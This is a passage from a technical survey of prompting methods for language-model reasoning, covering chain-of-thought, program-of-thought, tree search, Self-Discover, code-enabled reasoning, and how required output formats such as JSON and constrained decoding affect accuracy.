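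GPT-4-Turbo showed a similar decline on longer versions of some tasks from earlier chain-of-thought papers. When it had to join the last letters of a long list of words, its answers tended to contain the right letters in the wrong order or number. The exception was coin flips, where the model had to say whether a coin was still heads up after a series of people had flipped it or left it alone. Its accuracy on this task fell below 90% only at 31 steps. Replacing correct demonstrations with incorrect ones again lowered accuracy only slightly, from 98.9% to 96.8% on coin flips and from 51.1% to 48.1% on last letters.

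One explanation for the decline is that small errors build up over many steps. To test this, Stechly and colleagues used nested expressions such as 3 / (9 − (5 + 1)), in which every intermediate result is a single digit. Only 118 one-step calculations of this kind exist, and five models got all of them right. GPT-4-Turbo still failed on long expressions, so the researchers attribute its failures to not having learned the procedure rather than to errors in carrying out its steps. But simplifying a long expression also requires finding the innermost brackets and copying everything else correctly, which the one-step calculations did not test.

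These models are two generations or more behind current ones. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) includes a summary of a Gemini model's reasoning on a problem with blocks numbered up to at least 50. To free block b3, the model lists the seven blocks above it. The problem gave their positions in no particular order, so the model probably worked through the tower one block at a time, though Google's interface does not show the full reasoning trace.

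### Demonstrations and reasoning models

Reasoning models write long rationales by default, and demonstrations can interfere with them. DeepSeek tested R1 without demonstrations because it was concerned that they would lower the model's score, and OpenAI advises against chain-of-thought prompts for its reasoning models. Demonstrations may interfere because they are usually short solutions written for weaker models.

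Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, ruled this out by using long traces from DeepSeek-R1 as demonstrations. For each test question, they searched 114,000 solved problems for the closest matches. Accuracy fell in all five open reasoning models they tested. On AIME 2025, one demonstration lowered it by roughly 6 to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, one demonstration lowered it by 1 to 5% and three by 4 to 8%. Two of the models had been trained on R1's traces, so an unfamiliar style cannot explain their drop.

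The researchers found two patterns in the failures. In one, the model treated the new question as the old one and copied its steps. One test question was about eight-digit numbers, made from the digits 1 to 8, that are divisible by 22. The demonstration used the same digits to make two four-digit numbers as close together as possible, and split the digits into groups that each added up to about 18. The model reused this split and concluded that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions must each add up to 18. This is true, because no other pair of sums gives a multiple of 11, but the model did not derive it from the divisibility rule for 11. It also overlooked the requirement that the last digit be even.

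In the other pattern, a model failed to carry over a strategy that would have helped. A demonstration turned a rule about neighbours into an explicit list of forbidden pairs. The new question was about a row of 16 chairs in which no occupied chair may have both neighbours occupied. Listing the neighbours would have shown that the rule forbids three occupied chairs in a row, but the model skipped this step and forbade two in a row.

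Removing the demonstrations after the model had written its trace, but before it gave its answer, recovered part of the loss. Wang, Liang and colleagues then built a longer procedure, Insight-to-Solve. The model compares the two questions, works out which techniques from the demonstration should transfer, and solves the new question from those notes without seeing the old trace. An extended version also has the model criticise and revise its work. A fair comparison has to allow for the extra calls, so the researchers also let each model answer several times and take a majority vote. They matched the basic procedure with three votes and the extended one with 32, which they considered roughly comparable. The results on AIME 2025 were:

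| Model | No demonstration | Three votes | Insight-to-Solve | 32 votes | Extended version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36.0% | 39.3% | 41.3% | 44.7% | 42.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 42.0% | 46.7% | 48.0% | 52.0% | 51.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 50.0% | 51.3% | 54.0% | 62.0% | 60.0% |

Voting without demonstrations therefore gives most of the improvement. On GPQA, the basic procedure beat three votes by at most 0.2 points. Demonstrations can stop doing harm if the model has to work through them first, but these results give little reason to add this step.

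Telling reasoning models to reason does little to improve their accuracy. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked eight models each GPQA Diamond question 25 times per prompt. Compared with a request to answer directly, "Think step by step" raised average accuracy by 2.9% for o3-mini and 3.1% for o4-mini, and lowered it by 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Answers to the step-by-step prompt took 20 to 80% longer.

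The instruction helped models without reasoning training more than those with it, with the largest gain, 13.5%, for Gemini 2.0 Flash. It also made some of them less reliable. The share of questions that Gemini 1.5 Pro got right all 25 times fell by 17.2%, which suggests that writing a rationale sometimes led it away from answers it would otherwise have given consistently. The direct-answer prompt is also a weak baseline because it told models not to explain anything, while many of them wrote a short rationale when given neither instruction.

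### Writing the rationale as a program

Some methods change the structure of the rationale to suit the task. *Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022) introduced program-of-thought prompting for numerical problems. The model writes its steps as Python, and an interpreter does the calculation. If a model gets each addition right 90% of the time, it has about a 0.5% chance of getting 50 in a row right, but a program can express all 50 in a short loop for the interpreter to run.

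The method works as follows:

1. The prompt shows a few questions, each with a short program. Every line is a step, and the variables have descriptive names such as "eaten_eggs".
2. The model writes a program for the new question. It can hand equations to SymPy, a Python library for algebra.
3. The interpreter runs the program and returns the result.
4. If the result still needs interpreting, the model gets it back with the question. For example, a program might find that two trains meet after 2.05 hours, and the model then has to turn this into a time of day and choose an option.

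Without demonstrations, models tended to write their reasoning in the program's comments. The researchers discouraged this by making the "#" symbol, which starts a comment in Python, slightly less likely.

With OpenAI's Codex, the method raised accuracy over a prose rationale by around 8 points on most of the math word problems and by 24 points on FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports with large numbers. The interpreter and the step-by-step program contributed differently to these gains, as a comparison with simpler versions shows:

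| Rationale (Codex) | GSM8K | FinQA |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | 63.1% | 40.4% |
| Prose, with a calculator correcting the sums | 65.4% | not tested |
| One equation, run by the interpreter | 45.8% | 58.9% |
| Program with variables named a, b, c | 60.2% | 61.6% |
| Program with descriptive names | 71.6% | 64.5% |

On FinQA, a single equation already brought most of the gain, so most of the improvement came from the interpreter. On GSM8K, a single equation did much worse than prose, even though the interpreter solved it perfectly. The model had to break these problems into steps before exact arithmetic could help, and the variable names added another 11 points. The calculator is a weaker test than it appears because its rigid rules for finding equations in the prose may have missed some.

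GPT-4, a stronger model, kept part of the benefit. It gained only 5 points on GSM8K, where its prose rationales already scored 92%, but 12 on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, and 16 on FinQA. Generated programs can contain harmful commands, so Chen and colleagues stopped them from importing other modules. An interpreter also cannot correct a model's misreading of a question. Among 198 failures on another set of financial questions, 47% came from giving a variable the wrong value, 33% from faulty logic, and another 15% from both. Chen and colleagues did not expect programs to suit commonsense questions.

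### Searching a tree of partial solutions

A model writing a chain of thought commits to each step as it goes. In Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24, and a bad first step can make that impossible. With chain-of-thought prompting, GPT-4 had already failed after the first step in about 60% of its attempts.

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, let the model explore several moves and abandon bad ones. The tree is in a program that controls the search, and the model sees only a piece of it in each call. *Framework of Thoughts* (2026), which provides general software for running chains, trees and graphs, uses the same game to show how such a tree grows. Anyone setting up a search has to make four choices:

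1. **What counts as a step.** It should be small enough for the model to suggest several good options and large enough to judge. In Game of 24, it is one equation. In crosswords, it is a word.
2. **How to generate options.** The model can write several independently, which suits long steps such as a plan for an essay, or list them in one response, which avoids repeats when steps are short.
3. **How to judge them.** The model can rate each partial solution by itself or compare several and vote.
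4. **How to search.** Breadth-first search keeps the best few partial solutions at each level. Depth-first search follows the most promising one until the model judges it hopeless, then backs up.

To make 24 from 4, 9, 10 and 13, the model might propose 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. It then rates the chance of reaching 24 from these numbers as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The program collects three ratings for each option, keeps the five best options and repeats the process. From 4, 4 and 10, the step 10 − 4 = 6 leaves 4 and 6, and 4 × 6 = 24.

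| Method (GPT-4, 100 hard games) | Games solved |
|---|---|
| One chain of thought | 4% |
| Most common answer from 100 chains | 9% |
| At least one correct answer among 100 chains | 49% |
| Tree, keeping one partial solution at each step | 45% |
| Tree, keeping five | 74% |

The search visited about 70 partial solutions per game and made four calls for each, or around 280 in all, according to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). Some of the gain therefore comes from extra computation. But 100 separate chains solved at most 49% of games, even with a perfect judge to pick out the right answer, so the tree's focus on promising positions also mattered.

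On mini crosswords, tree search got 60% of words right, compared with 15.6% for chain-of-thought prompting, and solved 4 of 20 puzzles. Without backtracking it got only 20% of words right, though that version also had fewer steps. GPT-4 sometimes ruled out correct words because they were rare, such as "agend", which it classified as a misspelling of "agenda". When the researchers turned pruning off, the search found solutions to three puzzles it had missed, but overall accuracy fell because it wasted steps elsewhere.

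The tree helped less on other tasks. On a writing task, GPT-4 rated the coherence of its passages at 7.56 out of 10, compared with 6.93 for a chain, but having the model revise a direct answer up to five times scored 7.67. A simplified tree raised accuracy from 86% to 90% on GSM8K and from 82% to 83% on StrategyQA, a set of commonsense questions. The method therefore suits problems in which early choices matter and the model can judge which positions are good.

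In some domains, a program can do part of the judging. *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (2026) gives a block-stacking example in which a simulator checks whether a plan reaches the goal. The check prevents the search from accepting a false solution, but a bad estimate along the way can still make it discard a correct branch.

### Letting the model plan its own structure

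Someone has to design the steps and ratings for each tree. Zhou, Pujara and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Discover*, instead had the model put together a structure from a list of 39 general pieces of advice, such as breaking a problem into parts or questioning its assumptions. The model plans once for each type of task, using a few example questions without answers:

1. **Select.** It picks the pieces of advice that seem useful for the task.
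2. **Adapt.** It rewrites them to fit. For arithmetic, "break the problem into sub-problems" might become "calculate each operation in order".
3. **Implement.** It turns the result into a plan with named fields, similar to JSON. The prompt includes a plan that a person wrote for a different task.

The model then answers each question by filling in the fields. One task is to name the shape in a line drawing from its coordinates. Following the plan, the model listed the start and end of every segment, then checked whether the path closed. It found seven points on a closed path and answered "heptagon". With an ordinary chain of thought, the model had written early on that the path did not close.

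| Model and method | BIG-Bench Hard | Thinking for Doing | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-L, chain of thought | 60% | 40% | 42% |
| PaLM 2-L, Self-Discover | 67% | 69% | 50.5% |
| GPT-4, chain of thought | 75% | 52% | 71% |
| GPT-4, Self-Discover | 81% | 85% | 73% |

BIG-Bench Hard has 23 varied tasks, and the gains there were largest on those that need knowledge of the world. Thinking for Doing asks the model to choose an action by working out what the people in a story know and want. The researchers used 200 competition problems from MATH, so GPT-4's gain there amounts to four questions. A person could have solved 87.5% of the problems by following PaLM's plans, and about three-quarters of the failures came from calculation mistakes, which an interpreter might fix but a better plan would not.

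Self-Discover uses three calls to plan for each task, then one call per question. In a comparison on two of the tasks, it scored higher than a majority vote over ten chains, so its gains there did not come from making more calls. However, its prompts and answers are longer, and for MATH the researchers made a new plan for every question, which removes much of the saving in calls.

Each of the three stages improved GPT-4's accuracy on the four tasks where Zhou and colleagues tested them separately. The last stage gives the plan an order and puts it into named fields, so the test does not show whether the structure or the format helped. Experiments on JSON and other required formats test this more directly.

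### Combining prose and code

Program-of-thought prompting makes the model commit to code before it has seen any results. In *Code-Enabled Language Models Can Outperform Reasoning Models on Diverse Tasks*, Zhang, Colas and colleagues (2025) let models switch between prose and code. The model has up to ten turns, and in each one it can reason in words, run Python and read the output. For example, it might draft a paragraph, run code to check that each sentence ends with the required word, and fix any that do not.

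Zhang and colleagues also gave each model two demonstrations from its own earlier attempts. The model tried five practice problems six times each. The researchers kept the better half of the attempts, tested each one as a demonstration for the other four problems, and chose the two that helped most. This was meant to find methods that carry over to new problems, which the reasoning models in *From Harm to Help* had trouble applying. The selection took 90 attempts per task and cost less than $25 per model for all eight tasks. Later work builds guidance from successful traces on a larger scale.

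The researchers compared four ordinary models with reasoning models from the same developers. These are the average scores across the four pairs:

| Task | Ordinary model, prose | Ordinary model, code and demonstrations | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following precise instructions (IFBench) | 35.2 | 50.3 | 42.1 |
| Writing under constraints (Collie) | 26.5 | 53.6 | 39.5 |
| Reading comprehension (MuSR) | 56.2 | 62.8 | 53.7 |
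| Listing unrelated words | 76.1 | 83.9 | 75.9 |
| Correcting typos | 52.3 | 70.2 | 57.8 |
| Making a target from ten numbers (Countdown) | 39.7 | 89.5 | 81.6 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 35.0 | 48.8 | 71.8 |
| Logic puzzles | 51.2 | 72.7 | 72.8 |

The code-enabled models did better on six tasks and about as well on logic puzzles, while using 10 to 81% fewer tokens than the reasoning models. AIME was the clear exception. The models also used different mixtures of prose and code. In a sample of traces from Gemini 2.0 Flash, about 80% of the reasoning on logic puzzles was in code, compared with about 20% on AIME and 10% on the word lists.

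Code and demonstrations did far more together than either did alone. The figures below average each model's scores over the eight tasks:

| Model | Prose | Prose with demonstrations | Code without demonstrations | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 44.7 | 50.1 | 50.6 | 70.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47.6 | 53.5 | 50.5 | 68.0 |

A code interpreter is of limited use to a model that has not learned how to use it. On Countdown, access to code without demonstrations lowered DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 22.1% to 12.6%, while adding demonstrations raised it to 71.6%. Extra computation also helped, as allowing ten turns instead of two improved DeepSeek's results by 21% and Gemini's by 15%.

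The comparison with reasoning models favours the code-enabled models, which had an interpreter and selected demonstrations, while the reasoning models had neither. It still shows that reinforcement learning can supply some of what prompting methods add from outside. DeepSeek-R1 solved 84.2% of the problems in Countdown, a game similar to Game of 24, by writing a single long trace, without a program to manage a search tree.

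Models that already reasoned well in prose also gained less from code and demonstrations. Averaged over the eight tasks, the two together added 28 points for Qwen 2.5 Coder, the weakest of the four ordinary models, 25 for DeepSeek V3, 20 for Gemini, and only 6 for Qwen 3 30B Instruct, the strongest. On Countdown, Qwen 3's accuracy fell from 94.7% in prose to 37.9% with code but no demonstrations. On AIME, however, it rose from 58.8% in prose to 74.1% with both, close to its reasoning counterpart's 75.3%. Four models are too few to establish a trend, and Zhang and colleagues did not test whether a reasoning model would gain as much from the same interpreter. They expect the two approaches to work well together, since other researchers have used reinforcement learning to make models better at using tools over many steps.

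## Experiments with required output formats

Program-of-thought prompting uses code because code can help a model reason. More often, developers require a format so that software can easily find the answer. Since 2024, researchers have disagreed about whether such requirements make models reason worse. They measure the effect as a format tax, the accuracy with free-form output minus the accuracy with the required format. If a model gets 80% right in prose and 74% in JSON, the tax is 6 points.

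A developer can ask for a format in the prompt, but the model may not follow it. Some companies also offer a JSON mode, which is meant to produce valid JSON but does not guarantee particular fields. Constrained decoding is stricter because it enforces a grammar, a set of rules for which texts are allowed, while the model writes.

### How constrained decoding works

Before a language model picks a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Constrained decoding blocks the tokens that would break the grammar and scales up the others:

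P′(*t*) = P(*t*) × V(*t*) / *Z*

Here P(*t*) is the model's own probability for token *t*, given the text so far. V(*t*) is 1 if the grammar allows *t* at this point and 0 otherwise. *Z* is the total probability of the allowed tokens, so dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a grammar allows only "Yes" or "No". The first token might then have these probabilities, with *Z* = 0.30:

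| First token | Without the constraint | With the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Let | 70% | 0% |
| No | 18% | 60% |
| Yes | 12% | 40% |

The model would probably have started a rationale with "Let's", but the constraint makes it answer at once. *CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a grammar allows only a finite set of answers, a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰, just as if it wrote no steps. The proof does not cover a JSON record with an open text field, because the model can write a rationale of any length in that field. Most of the dispute is about records of this kind.

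Constrained decoding can also distort the choice between allowed answers, because it checks one token at a time. Suppose a grammar accepts only "New York" or "Boston", and the model would have written "New Jersey" 89% of the time, "Boston" 10% and "New York" 1%. The grammar allows "New" as a first token, so the model picks it 90% of the time. The grammar then blocks "Jersey", which leaves only "York". The output is therefore "New York" 90% of the time, although the model gave "Boston" ten times the probability. Grammar-aligned decoding methods try to sample allowed answers in proportion to the probability of the whole answer, which would produce "Boston" 91% of the time. Exact sampling is impractical, so these methods approximate it, sometimes by generating many attempts.

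### The dispute over JSON, XML and YAML

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, asked five models to answer in prose, JSON, XML or YAML, another plain-text data format. The structured formats had two fields, one for the reasoning and one for the answer. The researchers used nine versions of each prompt, and these are the average scores on GSM8K:

| Model | Prose | JSON | XML | YAML | Unreadable JSON |
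|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3% | 89.2% | 88.2% | 87.4% | 0.03% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 86.5% | 84.2% | 85.6% | 79.5% | not reported |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.6% | 49.3% | 45.1% | 73.9% | 0.13% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 74.7% | 48.9% | 56.7% | 46.1% | 22.75% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5% | 23.4% | 79.8% | 80.6% | 60.07% |

The last column gives the share of JSON responses that a program could not read. Tam and colleagues concluded that these errors were not the main cause of the losses. This is clearly true of GPT-3.5 Turbo, but unreadable responses could account for nearly all of Claude 3 Haiku's loss. Specifying the fields lowered scores more than using JSON did. When the prompt asked for JSON without naming any fields, Claude 3 Haiku scored 87.0% and GPT-3.5 Turbo 74.7%, about as well as in prose.

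JSON mode gave the worst results, especially when the model had to join the last letters of several words. On this task, GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy was 56.7% in prose and 1.8% in JSON mode. Every JSON-mode response put the answer before the reasoning, so the rationale could not help the model reach the answer.

On some classification tasks, however, JSON mode did better than prose. When Gemini 1.5 Flash had to choose a patient's diagnosis from 49 options, its accuracy was 41.6% in prose and 84.9% in JSON mode. Tam and colleagues suggested that the format helped by narrowing the possible answers. Part of the gain may be an artefact of parsing. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) found that the parser used in this experiment often failed to extract the diagnosis from prose.

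The company .txt, which makes the constrained-decoding library Outlines, published a reply by Kurt, *Say What You Mean*. Kurt pointed out that the prompts for prose and JSON mode were different. One JSON-mode prompt contained the instruction "You must use the tool" but did not describe a tool, mention JSON or name the fields. One prose prompt had an example with two names, while the questions had four.

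Kurt also objected to using a second language model to extract the answers. He applied three parsers to the same recorded prose responses. A strict search pattern gave an accuracy of 35%, the language model 57% and a more flexible pattern 61%. The choice of parser alone therefore changed the accuracy by up to 26 percentage points.

With better prompts, LLaMA 3 8B did slightly better with constrained decoding than without it. Its accuracy rose from 77% to 78% on GSM8K, from 73% to 77% on last letters, and from 41% to 44% on Shuffled Objects, which requires tracking who has what after a series of swaps. However, the GSM8K and last letters prompts asked for JSON in both conditions, so those comparisons tested the effect of enforcing JSON and can't show whether the model reasons worse when it writes in JSON.

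Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, repeated the tests with a real prose condition and reproduced the results for LLaMA 3 8B, but not those for GPT-4o-mini. On Shuffled Objects, GPT-4o-mini scored 95.1% in prose and 89.8% with an enforced JSON schema (a specification of the record's fields). With three demonstrations, the gap widened, with scores of 92.7% in prose and 65.9% with the schema. Kurt was therefore right that poor prompts had exaggerated the losses, but better prompts did not remove them for every model.

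### Separating the request from the constraint

Asking a model for a format and enforcing that format with constrained decoding could each lower accuracy. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separated the two effects by running the same prompts with and without constrained decoding. It tested ten models on 500 competition problems from MATH, the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, and 500 logic puzzles from ZebraLogic. The four formats were JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX, each with a place for the reasoning followed by one for the answer. None of the models wrote a separate reasoning trace in these runs.

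| Model | Free-form accuracy | Change when requested | Change when also enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 42.9% | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2% | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
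| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

The first six are open-weight models, which anyone can download. For these, the researchers compared every combination of model, task and format, with and without enforcement, against free-form output. Of the 144 comparisons, 72 showed a significant loss and 4 a significant gain. Mathematics accounted for 40 of the losses and GPQA for only 6, though GPQA's 198 questions are too few to reveal modest differences.

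Asking for the format caused most of the accuracy loss. When the prompt included both the grammar and examples, the request lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing the format with constrained decoding lowered it by another 1.6. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with any significant effect, 36 already showed it before enforcement. Constrained decoding raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2% but did not improve the models' reasoning.

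One possible reason is that the formats changed how much the models wrote. Structured responses were shorter than free-form ones 71% of the time, and the median difference was 162 tokens. Right answers most often became wrong when the format made a response much shorter or much longer. Overall, about a quarter of right answers became wrong, but some of these would have changed anyway, because the models sampled tokens at random and answered each question only once.

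The average drop in mathematics scores also depended on the scoring method. It was 10.1 points with exact-match scoring, which missed correct answers in unfamiliar markup, and 6.6 points with a language model as judge, which recognised more of them.

The exceptions show that a required format can either prompt reasoning or disrupt it. On the logic puzzles, 16% of OLMo 3.1 32B's free-form responses were guesses without any reasoning, and a required reasoning field prevented this. GPT-5.4 nano lost 59 points on mathematics when Lee and colleagues enforced XML, because it filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of doing the calculation. Its score barely fell with enforced JSON, so they suspect that its training had prepared it for JSON but not for other grammars.

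In an open model, enforcing a format can also reduce accuracy more than requesting it does. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports tests of three models in which requesting JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points. Enforcing it lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points for Qwen3 8B but by 25.3 for Llama 3.1 8B. However, *Constrained Decoding* (2026) finds that enforcement consistently raises accuracy when the prompt and the grammar specify the same format, in which case the constraint should remove only invalid outputs. They did not match in the New York example, where the required form excluded the answer the model was generating. Even with matching prompts, reasoning inside JSON could do worse than free-form reasoning, which is consistent with Lee and colleagues' findings on requesting a format.

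### Detailed schemas on hard problems

A prompt that requests JSON is often longer and asks for more information, and either difference could lower accuracy regardless of the format. *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) controls for this with a prompt that asks for the same information in prose.

The JSON prompt was 1,774 characters long, compared with 82 for an ordinary request to think step by step. The model had to restate the problem, estimate its difficulty, list the known values and predict common mistakes. For every step, it then had to give a description, an expression, inputs, a result, a unit and a check. After the steps, it had to give another way to verify the answer, and then the answer itself. The detailed prose prompt asked for much the same content under plain headings.

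Fan tested these prompts on 100 problems from the hardest level of MATH and averaged three runs:

| Model | Step by step | Detailed prose | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

The extra instructions therefore lowered Haiku's accuracy by 8 points, and putting the response in JSON lowered it by another 28. XML had a similar effect. On the easier problems of GSM8K, JSON changed no model's accuracy by more than 4 points.

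Fan attributes the pattern to model capacity, arguing that keeping track of brackets, quotation marks and fields uses the same generation process as solving the problem. A model with spare capacity can do both, while one near its limit has less left for reasoning. Fan tested four models on four harder benchmarks and found that JSON output generally reduced a model's performance less if the model did well on the other benchmarks. This is suggestive, but the 16 model-benchmark combinations include only four models, so other differences between the models could explain the result.

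Fan also tested whether JSON lowered accuracy in a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7. On 133 AIME problems, its accuracy was 96.2% in prose and 91.0% in JSON. It solved ten problems only in prose and three only in JSON, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Two results for Claude Haiku 4.5

The two studies disagree most clearly about Haiku 4.5. Lee and colleagues found that requesting JSON raised its accuracy on mathematics by 1.1 points, while Fan found that it lowered accuracy by 36 points.

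The schemas were very different. Lee and colleagues used only a reasoning field and an answer field. When Fan tried simpler schemas in a separate set of runs, the loss disappeared:

| Required output | Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rationale | 86.0% | 59.0% |
| JSON with reasoning and answer | 90.3% | 58.3% |
| JSON with approach, steps and answer | 86.0% | 47.1% |
| Full JSON schema | 55.3% | 36.3% |

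With the same kind of schema, then, the studies agree that Haiku does not suffer.

Much of the accuracy loss under the full schema came from a limit on response length. Fan originally allowed 2,048 tokens, and 49% of Haiku's JSON responses reached that limit. The answer was the last field, so a response could end before the model wrote it. Fan reports no failures to extract an answer, but the scoring program used the last number in the text when it could not read the JSON. It could therefore extract a number from an unfinished calculation and mark it wrong. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, the same as in *The Format Tax*, only 2% of responses reached the limit and accuracy rose to 84.0%.

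That is still 4.7 points below the ordinary rationale but above the 80.7% for detailed prose, for which Fan reports no result with the larger limit. There is therefore little evidence that JSON lowers Haiku's score beyond the effect of filling in so many sections.

Differences in problem difficulty probably explain little of the disagreement. Fan used only the hardest problems and Lee and colleagues used a mixture, but Haiku's free-form scores were close, at 88.7% and 91.8%.

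Sonnet and Haiku also pose a problem for the capacity explanation. They are almost equal in capability, which Fan defines as free-form accuracy on the hard problems. Fan suggests that Sonnet has more capacity left over because it solves the same problems in a median of 94 tokens, against Haiku's 665. But this difference most directly explains why Haiku ran out of space. If the only other sign of spare capacity is that a model handles JSON well, the explanation becomes circular.

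When Fan later repeated the test with the full schema, Sonnet scored 60% and 63% instead of 93%, although its results with the simpler schemas stayed the same. Fan attributes the drop to a change in how Anthropic was running the model. Even so, the drop occurred only with the longest schema, which suggests that Sonnet's ability to handle it was fragile.

The results for GPT-4o-mini best support the idea that formatting competes with reasoning. None of its responses reached the length limit, and quadrupling that limit raised its score only from 34% to 36%. JSON with only two fields did not lower its score, and detailed prose lowered it by 8.6 points, but JSON with detailed content lowered it by 28 points. This fits Fan's account, though the same pattern could be expected if the model had seen few long mathematical solutions in JSON during training.

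### When format makes little difference

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, used causal inference to separate the effect of output format from that of other factors that vary with it. They found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios. In three of the other five, the effect also depended on the particular instructions. The reasoning model o3 was less sensitive to format than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

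These results are compatible with the losses on hard problems, since a format that is harmless on average can still be a bad choice for a particular model and task. In *The Format Tax*, nearly half the comparisons also showed no significant difference, although others showed large ones. Fan adds that the small effects on GSM8K are consistent with those of Yuan and colleagues.

Training may explain some of the variation. Schall and de Melo tested 11 models in *The Hidden Cost of Structure* and found that constrained decoding often helped base models, which have only learned to continue text. Models further trained to follow instructions more often did worse with it on tasks that required them to generate text. One possible reason is that these models can often follow a format without enforcement, so they have less to gain.

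The choice of format can matter even more when the task is to fill in a record. *Lost in Formatting* (2026) reports cases in document information extraction where switching only the output format changed the F1 score by over 40%. No format was best for every model and dataset.

Required formats can also make answers more predictable, which accuracy doesn't measure. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) asked models questions with many good answers, such as "Name a tree." Models already tended to give the same answers in prose, where oak made up 94% of the trees. In structured formats, their answers were slightly more predictable. The average surprisal, a measure of how unusual an answer is, fell from 1.80 to 1.58 bits, mostly because of a few models whose answers had been the most distinctive. A developer who wants varied ideas might therefore avoid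 asking for them in JSON.

### Reasoning first and formatting afterwards

The simplest fix is to put the reasoning field before the answer field. This would have prevented the worst failures of JSON mode, but the model would still have to reason inside the format.

Two-pass formatting avoids this. The model first answers the question without being given a format, then is asked in a second call to put its response into the required form. Tam and colleagues found that this gave nearly the same accuracy as prose for most models, with occasional conversion errors. In *The Format Tax*, it did significantly better than single-pass formatting in 42 of 72 comparisons and worse in 2, with an average gain of 6.8 points. It uses roughly twice as many tokens.

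The second call may do more than recover the accuracy lost to the required format. On GPQA, Qwen3 8B scored 7 points higher with two passes than with free-form output. The model can revise its answer while reformatting it, or supply a missing one, so the gain does not measure that loss alone.

A reasoning model can separate reasoning from formatting in a single call by writing its trace before the formatted response. When Lee and colleagues turned on these traces, results improved in 43 of 72 comparisons and got worse in 11. The average gain was 9.2 points, and the performance loss from requiring a format nearly disappeared on the reasoning tasks, though not on writing. Some traces probably ran into the 8,192-token limit. For example, OLMo 3 7B's free-form accuracy on logic puzzles fell from 69.3% to 51.7% when it wrote a trace first.

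Fan tried delayed formatting, in which the model solves the problem in ordinary language and then writes the JSON in the same response. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 82.0% for Haiku and from 37.4% to 56.7% for GPT-4o-mini, close to their scores without JSON. However, the delayed version also used a much shorter schema. Haiku had scored 86.0% with a similarly short schema and no delay, so the shorter schema could explain most of its improvement. GPT-4o-mini had scored only 47.1% under those conditions, so the delay may have helped it more.

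The same problem arises when a model has to use a tool. A function call is a structured request to another program, and some interfaces can force the model to produce one immediately. When forced to do this, GPT-4o-mini solved only 10% of the hard mathematics problems, compared with 60% in free-form output. When the interface let the model choose whether to make a call, GPT-4o wrote text alongside the call in 70 of 100 responses and did about as well as in prose, but GPT-4o-mini mostly did not use the tool. Allowing text before a function call therefore helps only if the model both writes the text and makes the call.

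### Making room for reasoning in the grammar

Constrained decoding can also leave space for a rationale. Banerjee and colleagues start with a grammar *G* for the answer and extend it to

*G*ₐ → *R G*

where *R* stands for the reasoning. Every valid output now consists of a rationale followed by an answer that obeys *G*. They prove that with a suitable *R*, a transformer can write down the steps of a Turing machine and then give its result. The extended grammar therefore restores the power that an answer-only grammar takes away, while still guaranteeing the form of the answer.

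The construction in the proof needs a different *R* for each Turing machine, so CRANE, the practical method, leaves the rationale unconstrained. It uses markers to turn the grammar on and off:

1. The model writes freely until it produces an opening marker, such as <<.
2. The program then blocks any token that would break the grammar.
3. When the model writes the closing marker, >>, it can write freely again. It can repeat this for several expressions in the same rationale.

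In one test, the model had to write a formula for the cost of hiring a vehicle, given variables for the start time, end time, free hours and price. When its output was constrained from the start, it wrote a valid formula that wrongly charged for the free hours. When it wrote an unconstrained rationale, its approach was right, but it used an operation that the checker did not accept. With CRANE, it wrote a valid, correct formula.

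Banerjee and colleagues compared these approaches on 100 problems of this kind, with results such as:

| Model | Constrained throughout | Free rationale | CRANE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Math 7B | 29% | 29% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26% | 30% | 33% |
| QwQ 32B | 38% | 43% | 46% |

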